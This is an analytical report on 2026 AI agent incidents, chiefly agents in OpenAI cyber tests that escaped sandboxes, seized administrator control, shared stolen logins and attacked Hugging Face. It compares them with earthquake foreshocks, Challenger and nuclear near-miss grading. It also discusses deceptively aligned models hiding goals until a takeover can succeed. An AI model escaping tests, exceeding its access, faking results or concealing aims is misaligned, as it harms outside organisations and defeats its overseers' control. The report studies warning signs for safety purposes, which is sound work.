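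OpenAI did act on the next one. The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, and the staff who investigated found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and told the supplier about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

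| Sign | Days before the attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees messages and forbidden internet access | About 46 | No halt to the tests |
| Security alert traced to ExploitGym agents | 14 | Staff let the test continue |
| Server failure and discovery of administrator control | 6 | Repairs, then tests resume after two days |

The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed particular escape routes, but the agents still had their reasons for looking for a way out. Repairing the damage from a small failure barely changes the chance of a large one if the cause is still there, as with the hidden flaw in the earlier numerical example.

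OpenAI's knowledge was also scattered. One team had seen the message board in May and the staff on duty had seen it on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or what it meant, when they dealt with the server in July. These facts were available within OpenAI before the attack, but no one had put them together.

The timeline does not fully support either OpenAI's or California's account of the attack. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but staff had noticed the signs at the time, so hindsight accounts for only part of the failure. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". By 7 July it would have been reasonable to expect agents in the same test to escape again, but much harder to predict that 700 of them would cooperate in an attack on another company. Similarly, seismologists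 in March 2011 could expect more earthquakes off Sanriku but could not predict that one would reach magnitude 9.

OpenAI's own account is the main source for the events of May and June. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response to them.

### What the companies found in their records afterwards

The attack prompted a search through old records, first at Anthropic. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the attack on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day, after finding signs that Claude may have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

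The earliest of the three break-ins dated to April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The State of AI, a news site, reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, without which these incidents might never have been listed anywhere.

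Seismologists do something similar when they search recordings after a mainshock and find small earthquakes that the catalogue had missed. The detailed Southern California catalogue that Trugman and Ross used is an example. But searching only the period before a mainshock can mislead, because a thorough search of any other period might find just as many small earthquakes.

Anthropic's search is fairly safe from this problem. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not anything had seemed wrong, and found six affected runs. It groups these into three incidents, according to an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The search therefore gives a rate with a known denominator, at least for the kinds of problem it could detect.

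OpenAI searched more deeply but less evenly, reviewing millions of runs and looking closely at the training of the model behind the attack. Agents in one training run had increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the serious ones, in which agents shared data they should not have had, became much more common.

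In earthquake terms, that is a fall in the b-value, because the share of large events grew while the total number hardly changed. The pattern might be a useful warning sign, but OpenAI reported it for a training run chosen because an attack followed. Helmstetter and colleagues used coin tosses to show how this kind of selection can produce a steady rise in random data. To find out whether the pattern is a warning sign, OpenAI would have to measure it the same way in models that never caused a serious incident. If most of those models show it too, it is an ordinary effect of training and doesn't help identify which models to worry about.

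The searches then spread, and Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real system during testing, Axios reported. By September, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

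Developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published new rules for itself, promising to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". If it keeps to them, the list of known incidents will include more small ones that lead to nothing, which a useful list needs as much as those that precede serious ones.

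It is too early to calculate an AI version of Jones's 6 percent, the share of small earthquakes that were followed by a larger one. The result would depend almost entirely on how small an incident can be and still be counted. Counting the GitHub posting, OpenAI had noticed four signs before the attack. Four would be 5 percent of 80 incidents but only 0.02 percent of 20,000, a low reading of "tens of thousands". Neither figure is a usable estimate, since the 80 include incidents after July and the larger total comes from several companies.

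### What connects the incidents

The incidents of 2026 include cases where one incident triggered another, where two shared a cause, and where one simply came before the other.

The best evidence of triggering comes from within OpenAI. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board and the accidental internet access existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for some of their workarounds, which made the model more likely to try them again. It thinks a habit of improvising ways to communicate, learned the same way, probably made the July message board more likely. Small failures in May may therefore have helped cause the large one in July by changing the model.

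Agents also brought one another into the attack. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the message board, where others picked them up. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined it. The researchers also traced who had given work to whom in a random sample of 30 agents, and found that 9 had received tasks that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. But the count comes from records, whereas seismologists can only estimate chains of triggered earthquakes with a model like ETAS.

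The activity died down partly because many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, whereas an aftershock sequence fades on its own.

On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found access material that agents in the previous incident had left behind. They used it to regain administrator control of the server and then took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

The strongest sign of a shared cause is the impossible task. The agents of 8 and 12 May could not do what OpenAI had asked because the files they needed were out of reach. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's tests no model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22 percent. Yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

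(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

This matters for claim (b), that nothing observable beforehand distinguishes small events that lead to large ones from those that don't. Seismologists have not found a feature that separates foreshocks from other earthquakes nearly as sharply. People could also have known about this feature before July, because ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. But OpenAI made the comparison after the attack, for a single test, and it shows which tasks led agents to the message board, not which incidents become serious.

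A later experiment, apparently on another company's model, gives some independent support to OpenAI's result. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task, to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the real benchmark, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* on the Russian technology site AndreyEx. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the live one. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. The evidence would be stronger if a second group of agents had been given solvable tasks, because the order never to give up could have been enough to cause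 the behaviour.

Anthropic's incidents look similar but seem to have had a different cause. Claude found real systems while searching for hidden information and mistook them for part of the exercise. The OpenAI agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, a conclusion Wijk and colleagues drew from the agents' written reasoning. Clearer instructions and a closed network might have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped the OpenAI agents, because they already knew they were going beyond their task.

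No one has shown that the Anthropic incidents caused the OpenAI attack or vice versa. Lowenstein Sandler warns that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

The UK AI Security Institute's tests are a separate case too. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). OpenAI has said that an incident involving the institute was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). In the tests at all three organisations, agents worked with reduced safeguards and some way to reach the internet. This shared setup is enough reason to expect similar failures in other tests run the same way, but only a weak reason to treat the incidents as one cluster.

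### How people interpreted the attack

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, people disagreed about what the attack meant. Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it a "warning shot" in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, took it as a reason to stop making models smarter, probably by international agreement. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called it a "wake-up call" and expected more autonomous cyberattacks if development continued on its current path.

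Other experts in the same story saw the attack as part of the trial and error of improving cybersecurity, and no cause for panic. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the skills that let models attack systems also help defend them. He added that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

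His point about money is a good reason to be sceptical of how OpenAI presents the attack, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attack was serious, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI said anything, and outside investigators later read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts.

Another interpretation blames the design of the test. On this view, OpenAI had set impossible tasks, rewarded workarounds during training and removed safeguards, so the outcome should perhaps not have surprised anyone. OpenAI's findings about unsolved tasks support much of this. In August, the company still used the term "warning shot" and took the attack as evidence of what capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. The two views are compatible, because bad test design can explain why the agents looked for a way out, while the scale of what followed depended on how capable and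 persistent they were.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety, and that he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

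If the attack resulted mainly from bad tests and poor oversight, incidents should become smaller and shorter as companies fix those problems. If it reflects growing capability, larger incidents should follow despite the fixes. The incident of 20 September partly supports both interpretations. After OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run still got out and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with about eight days for the attack on Hugging Face. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before a person stepped in.

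### Whether the attack was a foreshock

The attack on Hugging Face cannot yet be called a foreshock, because no clearly larger, related incident had become public by late November 2026. The known later incidents were smaller. On 18 November, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By this report's definitions, that was a near miss.

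Larger disruptions that month hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American aviation authority, and the Secretary of Homeland Security mentioned a contact who suspected AI. But investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, and officials and the companies reported no evidence of a link, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An earlier event is a foreshock only if the larger event that follows is related to it.

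The answer could change depending on how people measure size, and there is no agreed scale. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets. The Hugging Face attack did more harm to outsiders, but the agents may have gained more control in the 19 July takeover. The takeover used material left over from earlier activity, so the two events were related. If control is the measure, the Hugging Face attack may therefore already be a foreshock.

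If the Hugging Face attack is the largest incident in its cluster, it is the mainshock for now, as the magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Sanriku was for 51 hours until a larger one followed. The takeover of the internal server on 26 June then counts as a foreshock, because it was smaller, happened 15 days earlier, and involved the same test and the same internal service. The May messages also qualify if a gap of two months is close enough. The GitHub posting is a doubtful case, because it showed the same tendency as the attack but no known chain of events connects the two. Anthropic's April incidents came earlier, but that alone does not make them foreshocks.

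More than 50 of the incidents that OpenAI admitted to California were not public when the state sued. If one of them was larger than the attack on Hugging Face and related to it, the labels are wrong, and only people inside the company could know.

Nobody has agreed how long to wait for a larger incident, either. Most earthquakes that follow a foreshock do so within days, so a quiet week is some evidence that no larger one is coming. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned in September that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. On that timescale, the four quiet months after July are very weak evidence that no larger AI incident is coming.

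## The dispute over whether AI warning shots can be recognised in time

After the attack on Hugging Face, some people called it a warning shot and others blamed a badly designed test. Disputes like this combine two questions. One is whether an event is evidence that a much worse failure may come, and the other is whether people will act on it. People can ignore strong evidence or react strongly to an event that is hardly evidence.

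"Warning shot" can mean either evidence of a danger or an event that makes people take the danger seriously, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an online discussion from 2020, two participants argued at length before noticing that they meant different things by the term. Their example was an AI system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. One considered this a minor warning shot because it was evidence that a badly chosen reward leads to bad behaviour. The other meant an event that would alarm people who ignore such evidence, and assumed that someone would have to die or lose millions of dollars.

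### Gwern's argument about the Sydney chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened or insulted some users. Zvi's newsletter *AI #1* gives the example of Marvin von Hagen, who had posted Sydney's rules on Twitter. The chatbot told him that its rules were more important than not harming him. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* points to an earlier sign, a forum post of 23 November 2022 in which a user in India complained that a preview version was misbehaving.

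In August 2024 the writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, used the reaction to Sydney to argue that there will be no AI warning shots. The argument runs as follows:

1. A warning shot does no great harm. If it did, people would call it a disaster.
2. A harmless failure looks clumsy or even funny, so anyone can read it as a minor bug.
3. The developer patches the bug and the public gets used to it, so the next failure of the same kind attracts less attention.
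4. People who promise to worry after a warning shot rarely specify what it would look like. In practice they mean an event that convinces them, which makes the promise circular.

Gwern writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated the behaviour of its chatbot Sydney as an easily patched bug, and users turned it into songs and memes. Gwern compares Sydney's threats with those of a small child, which amuse adults because nearly all children grow up to be moral. Nobody has a similar guarantee about AI systems, so finding a model's threats funny today is no reason to expect later models to be safe.

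Whether a warning shot must be harmless depends partly on how the term is defined. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a definition that requires a global catastrophe. Gwern's argument doesn't depend on the definition, because people can also disagree about what a harmful failure means.

Even if anyone can read an AI failure as a minor bug, it does not follow that nobody can recognise it as a warning. Almost all evidence has an innocent explanation. The strength of the warning depends on how much more likely the failure was if there is a serious problem than if there is only a minor bug.

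Suppose that someone in early 2023 saw a 20 percent chance that existing training methods could not reliably control more capable models. If they could not, let the chance that a new chatbot would threaten its users be 50 percent. If they could, let it be 10 percent, since a rushed launch can go wrong anyway. After the threats, the chance that the methods were unreliable is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56 percent.

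There is still a 44 percent chance that Sydney was only a minor bug, so a reasonable person could believe it. But the threats would have been substantial evidence against that explanation. Someone who thought the threats equally likely under both explanations should have stayed at 20 percent. The disagreement is about how likely the threats were under each, which further facts can help settle.

Some of those facts became known within weeks. On 15 February 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised at how poor the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a chatbot's behaviour) seemed to be. He also raised the more worrying possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. In March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, and OpenAI's own GPT-4 chatbot seldom failed in the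 same ways. This suggests that Microsoft's version had a fixable fault, although fine-tuning might still fail on much more capable models.

Gwern replies that the patches fixed nothing fundamental, and points out that later models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, could also behave like Sydney. But Gwern's explanation is that these models had learned about Sydney from articles and posts on the web. Several models imitating one well-known character are not independent failures, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than Sydney alone.

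Some people did see Sydney as a warning at the time; one post was titled *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*. Gwern's argument is therefore more convincing as a prediction about how most people will react. Companies have commercial reasons to treat a failure as a bug, and the public pays less attention to each new one. Both make action less likely, but neither stops careful observers from working out what a failure means.

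### Whether small failures will come first

Even careful observers can judge only the failures they see, and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether small failures will come before a catastrophic one. Researchers who think they will argue that abilities improve gradually. They expect weaker systems to lie badly, get caught stealing or misjudge what they can get away with, long before any system can cause a catastrophe.

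In the 2020 discussion, the participant who had called the boat race a warning shot gave rough probabilities, assuming that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can do each level of damage.

| Kind of early failure | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime, such as embezzling money | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | 60% |
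| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

Hubinger, whose post started the discussion, thinks that failures from deceptive alignment will probably come without warning. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend, but it behaves well in training because bad behaviour would lead them to change or replace it. It therefore has a reason not to act on those goals until it can succeed.

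A deceptive model might still act too early if it expected to be replaced by a model with different goals. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because he expects most AI systems to be very similar and many to share the same goals. Replacing one would then do little to hinder those goals, so the models could wait. When they did act, they could act together, and people might be unable to recover.

The other participant objected that this requires a sudden jump in ability, from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can coordinate a takeover. A third view was that this could also happen with gradual progress. A system needs separate abilities to take over, to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work. If the last two develop first, the system will not try until it is likely to succeed. Similarly, a crew planning a mutiny can keep quiet until it is strong enough,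 even if its discontent has grown slowly.

This is a good reply to the claim that gradual progress guarantees a failed takeover attempt, but it is less convincing for smaller failures. People often deceive each other about money and work without waiting for a chance to seize power, and an AI system might similarly trick a chief executive out of a company's money. Hubinger also accepts that a model that hides its deception badly would probably be caught in training. He would not call that a warning shot, because the developer would not release the model. But it would still be evidence, and in 2026 OpenAI continued its tests after seeing early signs of trouble.

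The agent incidents of 2026 fit the expectation that small failures come early, but they are little evidence against Hubinger's prediction, which is about models that hide their intentions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their own reasoning that they were going beyond their task, and investigators could read that reasoning.

The two views differ most about what a quiet period means. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has dangerous hidden goals, and that a safe model never misbehaves in a worrying way. If a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance of giving itself away within a year, a quiet year lowers the 10 percent to about 2 percent:

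(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2 percent.

If a dangerous model is good at waiting and has only a 5 percent chance of giving itself away in a year, a year without warning signs lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

Fixing AI failures can make an absence of warnings even harder to interpret. If developers train away every failure they notice, they will see fewer failures whether the models have become safe or have become better at hiding unsafe behaviour. A lack of foreshocks doesn't prove that a geological fault is safe either, since about half of large earthquakes have none. But unlike a fault, a deceptive model might change its behaviour because it is being watched.

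A lack of warning signs is more informative if testers know how often they would detect a dangerous model. Seismologists similarly need to know how complete an earthquake catalogue is before they can conclude anything from a gap in it. Testers could estimate their detection rate by training some models to have hidden goals and checking how many their tests find. However, a model that developed hidden goals by itself might be harder to detect than one trained to have them.

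### Hindsight

After a serious failure, people tend to overestimate how clear the earlier signs were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003.

He gave students in Israel a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how it ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred, so three received a false account. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

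| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate after reading that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The estimates in the last column add up to 171 percent. The same facts cannot have made all four outcomes that likely, which means much of the apparent predictability came from knowing the outcome. Across six versions of the experiment, people rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened. This held in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

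Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. After a serious AI failure, people may similarly pick out the small failures that fit it and forget the others.

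In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still overestimated how much they would have known without it, and how much other people had known.

Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average estimates of 60.7 percent when participants judged with hindsight and 49.5 percent when the same people judged as if they did not yet know the outcome, so the bias depends partly on the instructions people are given.

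*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found the reverse of the usual effect on two of its three measures. Participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them. On the third measure, they still misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened. Hindsight bias is therefore probably real but less consistent than the 1975 results suggest. A written prediction avoids the memory problem because it records what people expected beforehand.

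Hindsight bias doesn't mean there were no useful signs. OpenAI's staff, for example, noticed several before the attack on Hugging Face. But the bias is a reason to rely more on records from the time than on later claims that the attack was obviously coming.

### Near misses and the Challenger launch

People can also take a near miss as a sign of safety. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

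In a second experiment, two groups received the same information about the chance of failure, but only one also read about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Its members felt safer even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of that chance. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how near misses affect decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig in a storm's path. People took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Both descriptions fit the same event, so Gwern is right that people can read one near miss in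 opposite ways. But the experiments also show that a clearer account of what nearly happened can change their decisions.

The best-known real case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers had found these rings damaged after several earlier flights.

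The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book about the launch decision, called what happened the normalisation of deviance. The design did not allow for the damage engineers first found, but they analysed it, judged the safety margin sufficient and recommended flying again. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until NASA and the booster's manufacturer treated it as normal. In Vaughan's account, they mostly followed their usual procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

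The 24 safe flights before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. Even if each flight had a 12 percent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.88^24). The safe flights should have made people somewhat more confident, but they could not show that the risk was small.

The damaged rings provided better evidence. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the manufacturer's engineers warned that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. The people discussing the warning compared the temperatures of flights with damage but left out the flights without any. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included both, and found damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The temperature at the Challenger launch was close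 to freezing.

The danger was therefore at least partly recognisable in advance. The engineers recognised it and recommended a delay, but their managers overruled them. The launch involved both a failure to read the evidence, in the incomplete comparison, and a failure to act on a warning that some people had understood.

Organisations can avoid the normalisation of deviance. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA was better at recording and using near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The shuttle Columbia, which was lost in 2003, flew in a period when staff reported few near misses.

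### What makes people act

The response to an event doesn't depend simply on the harm it causes or the quality of the evidence. AI Impacts rates a number of events by how relevant they were to the risk that campaigners cared about, how much harm they did and what followed:

| Event | Relevance to the risk | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | High | Too small to measure | No new American nuclear plants started for decades |
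| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | High | Significant in one region | A global treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Low | None | Growing European opposition to genetically modified food |
| COVID-19 and the possibility of a laboratory leak, 2019 | Unclear | Significant worldwide | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

The table can't show that each event caused what followed. For example, American nuclear regulation was already getting stricter before Three Mile Island, and companies had already cancelled many planned plants. But the Dolly case suggests that an event can help change policy even if it provides little evidence of the danger, and COVID-19 suggests that even enormous harm may not be enough to change policy.

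*Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to expect a poor response to AI disasters. Any disaster that humanity survives will probably come from a fairly weak system, so companies can argue that the solution is a better system. For instance, if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might call for faster work on AI that defends against pandemics.

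The August 2025 page describes the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". The response in 2026 was stronger. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and searched old records, American agencies published guidance on control incidents, and California sued OpenAI. However, these measures mostly address how companies test and supervise AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop companies from building more capable ones, which these measures don't do.

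In August 2026, supporters of a halt to further advances in AI published a framework for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. It has eight conditions:

- The event is likely to happen.
- It comes early enough for people to respond.
- It makes a strong emotional impression.
- It is sudden, so that people don't get used to it gradually.
- It surprises the people whose minds it needs to change.
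- People believe that AI caused it.
- It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI.
- A suitable policy is ready, with people in a position to promote it.

The framework applies the first seven to several kinds of event. A pandemic started with the help of AI would be shocking, but investigators might never establish where the virus came from, let alone whether AI had helped. Governments might also want more AI to develop treatments. Armed police robots would make a strong impression, but people may already be used to military drones and robots.

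A cyberattack on vital services might have the best chance of being noticed. In 2015 an attack cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but it left little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, yet it caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States and drew a response from the White House. Even after a similar attack by AI, many people might call for more AI to defend against the next one.

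According to the framework, there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. This is plausible, but a long list of conditions can make success look less likely than it is. Suppose an event occurs and has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the other seven conditions. If these chances are independent, it has about a 21 percent chance of meeting all seven (0.8^7). With five such events, the chance that at least one meets all seven is about 69 percent.

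That figure is probably too high, because the events would not be independent. If no policy is ready for the first event, none may be ready for the next. Repeated events also become less surprising, as Gwern argues. But the framework acknowledges that several incomplete warnings might together achieve what none could alone. It also leaves near misses by uncontrolled AI systems for later work, although the incidents of 2026 make them an obvious case to examine.

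The conditions are mainly about whether people will act on an event, not whether the event is evidence. People only need to believe that AI was responsible, so an event could meet every condition even if AI had played no part. The seventh condition assumes that the right response is to restrain AI development, so someone who thinks better testing is enough would judge success differently.

### Deciding in advance what would count

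One answer to these doubts is for a company or government to write down beforehand which observable events would count as warnings, what action each requires and who must carry it out. Gwern's circular promise to worry after a convincing event would become a rule such as "if an agent reaches the internet from a closed test, the test stops until we know why". Anyone with access to the records could check whether this had happened.

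Japan's earthquake advisories already follow a fixed rule of this kind, and the commission on the L'Aquila earthquake recommended a similar approach.

A precaution that costs C and would prevent a failure costing L is worthwhile when the chance of the failure is greater than C/L. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, a small failure raised the chance of a large one from 1.1 to 5.3 percent. If a pause costs a fiftieth as much as the large failure, the threshold is 2 percent, so the small failure should trigger a pause. About 19 in 20 such pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. It is better to agree on the threshold beforehand, because after a few uneventful pauses people may conclude that the warnings were worthless.

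If OpenAI had had a rule to halt work after an escape until someone found the cause, it would have applied in late May 2026. No one can know whether the rule would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but staff would not have had to decide under pressure how seriously to take each new sign.

Rules set in advance can miss important failures because nobody can list them all. Few people in 2022, for example, would have thought of a search engine that threatens its users. A broader rule, such as one covering any attempt to get around a control, would catch more unexpected failures but cause more false alarms and leave more room to argue about whether an event qualifies.

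A company may also drop its commitment when keeping it becomes expensive. Publishing the rule and letting an outside body decide when it applies would make this harder, but only a law or contract could force the company to comply. Public rules would also make it harder for campaigners to lower the standard after an event and present a weak sign as a serious warning. Exaggerated warnings can make people less willing to believe later ones.

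Rules that respond only to visible failures would not help with a model that waits before misbehaving. Rules would also have to specify how good the tests must be before a clean result counts as reassuring. If testers find only half of the models in which they planted hidden goals, a clean result lowers a 10 percent chance of such goals only to about 5 percent, and that assumes real hidden goals are as easy to detect as planted ones.

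## Judging a near miss by the safeguards that were left

Nuclear engineers do not have to wait and see whether a small failure leads to a disaster. They can estimate how likely it was to have become one, given the safeguards that still worked. The result is a conditional probability:

P(disaster | the failures that occurred).

An earthquake is called a foreshock only if a larger one follows, but a near miss can have been likely to end in disaster even if nothing worse ever happens.

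### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded near misses this way since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Here disaster means core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break up or melt. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong.

The calculation needs a risk model of the plant, built from event trees. Each tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and splits at every safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path. Adding the chances of all the paths that end in core damage gives the total chance of core damage.

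NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process, which has six main steps:

1. Collect the reports that plants must file by law when safety equipment fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly.
2. Discard those with little bearing on core damage, which is about 85 percent of them.
3. Establish what failed, for how long, and what else was out of service at the time.
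4. Mark the failed equipment as failed in the plant's risk model.
5. Calculate the chance of core damage, allowing for staff who might repair the equipment or find another way to cool the reactor.
6. Have a second analyst check the result and, if the event is a precursor, give the plant's operator 30 days to comment.

The third step matters because two minor faults can overlap. Suppose one of a plant's two backup generators fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous test. If the other was under maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working backup for those five days.

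The fourth step follows a rule called "failure memory", which the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) explains. Equipment that failed in the real event counts as failed, but equipment that worked keeps its normal chance of failing. A lucky escape therefore doesn't make the event look safer, though it often does when people judge near misses by intuition. Analysts also don't invent failures, such as by supposing that a more important pump broke instead of the one that did.

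Some faults have no immediate effect because nothing happens that requires the broken equipment. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a pump is broken for three months, and a disturbance that needs it occurs once in ten years on average. The chance of one during those three months is about 2.5 percent. If the remaining safeguards would fail in 1 of 1,000 such disturbances, the fault added about 1 in 40,000 to the chance of core damage.

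An event is generally a precursor if this figure is at least 1 in a million, although the threshold for some shutdowns is higher. At 1 in 10,000 the event is an "important" precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 it is a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 has the highest estimated chance of core damage on NRC's list of significant precursors, at 40 percent. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators had to cool it with pumps that normally do other jobs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that nothing required the plant to keep the necessary spare parts in stock, and that workers had little time for their improvised repairs.

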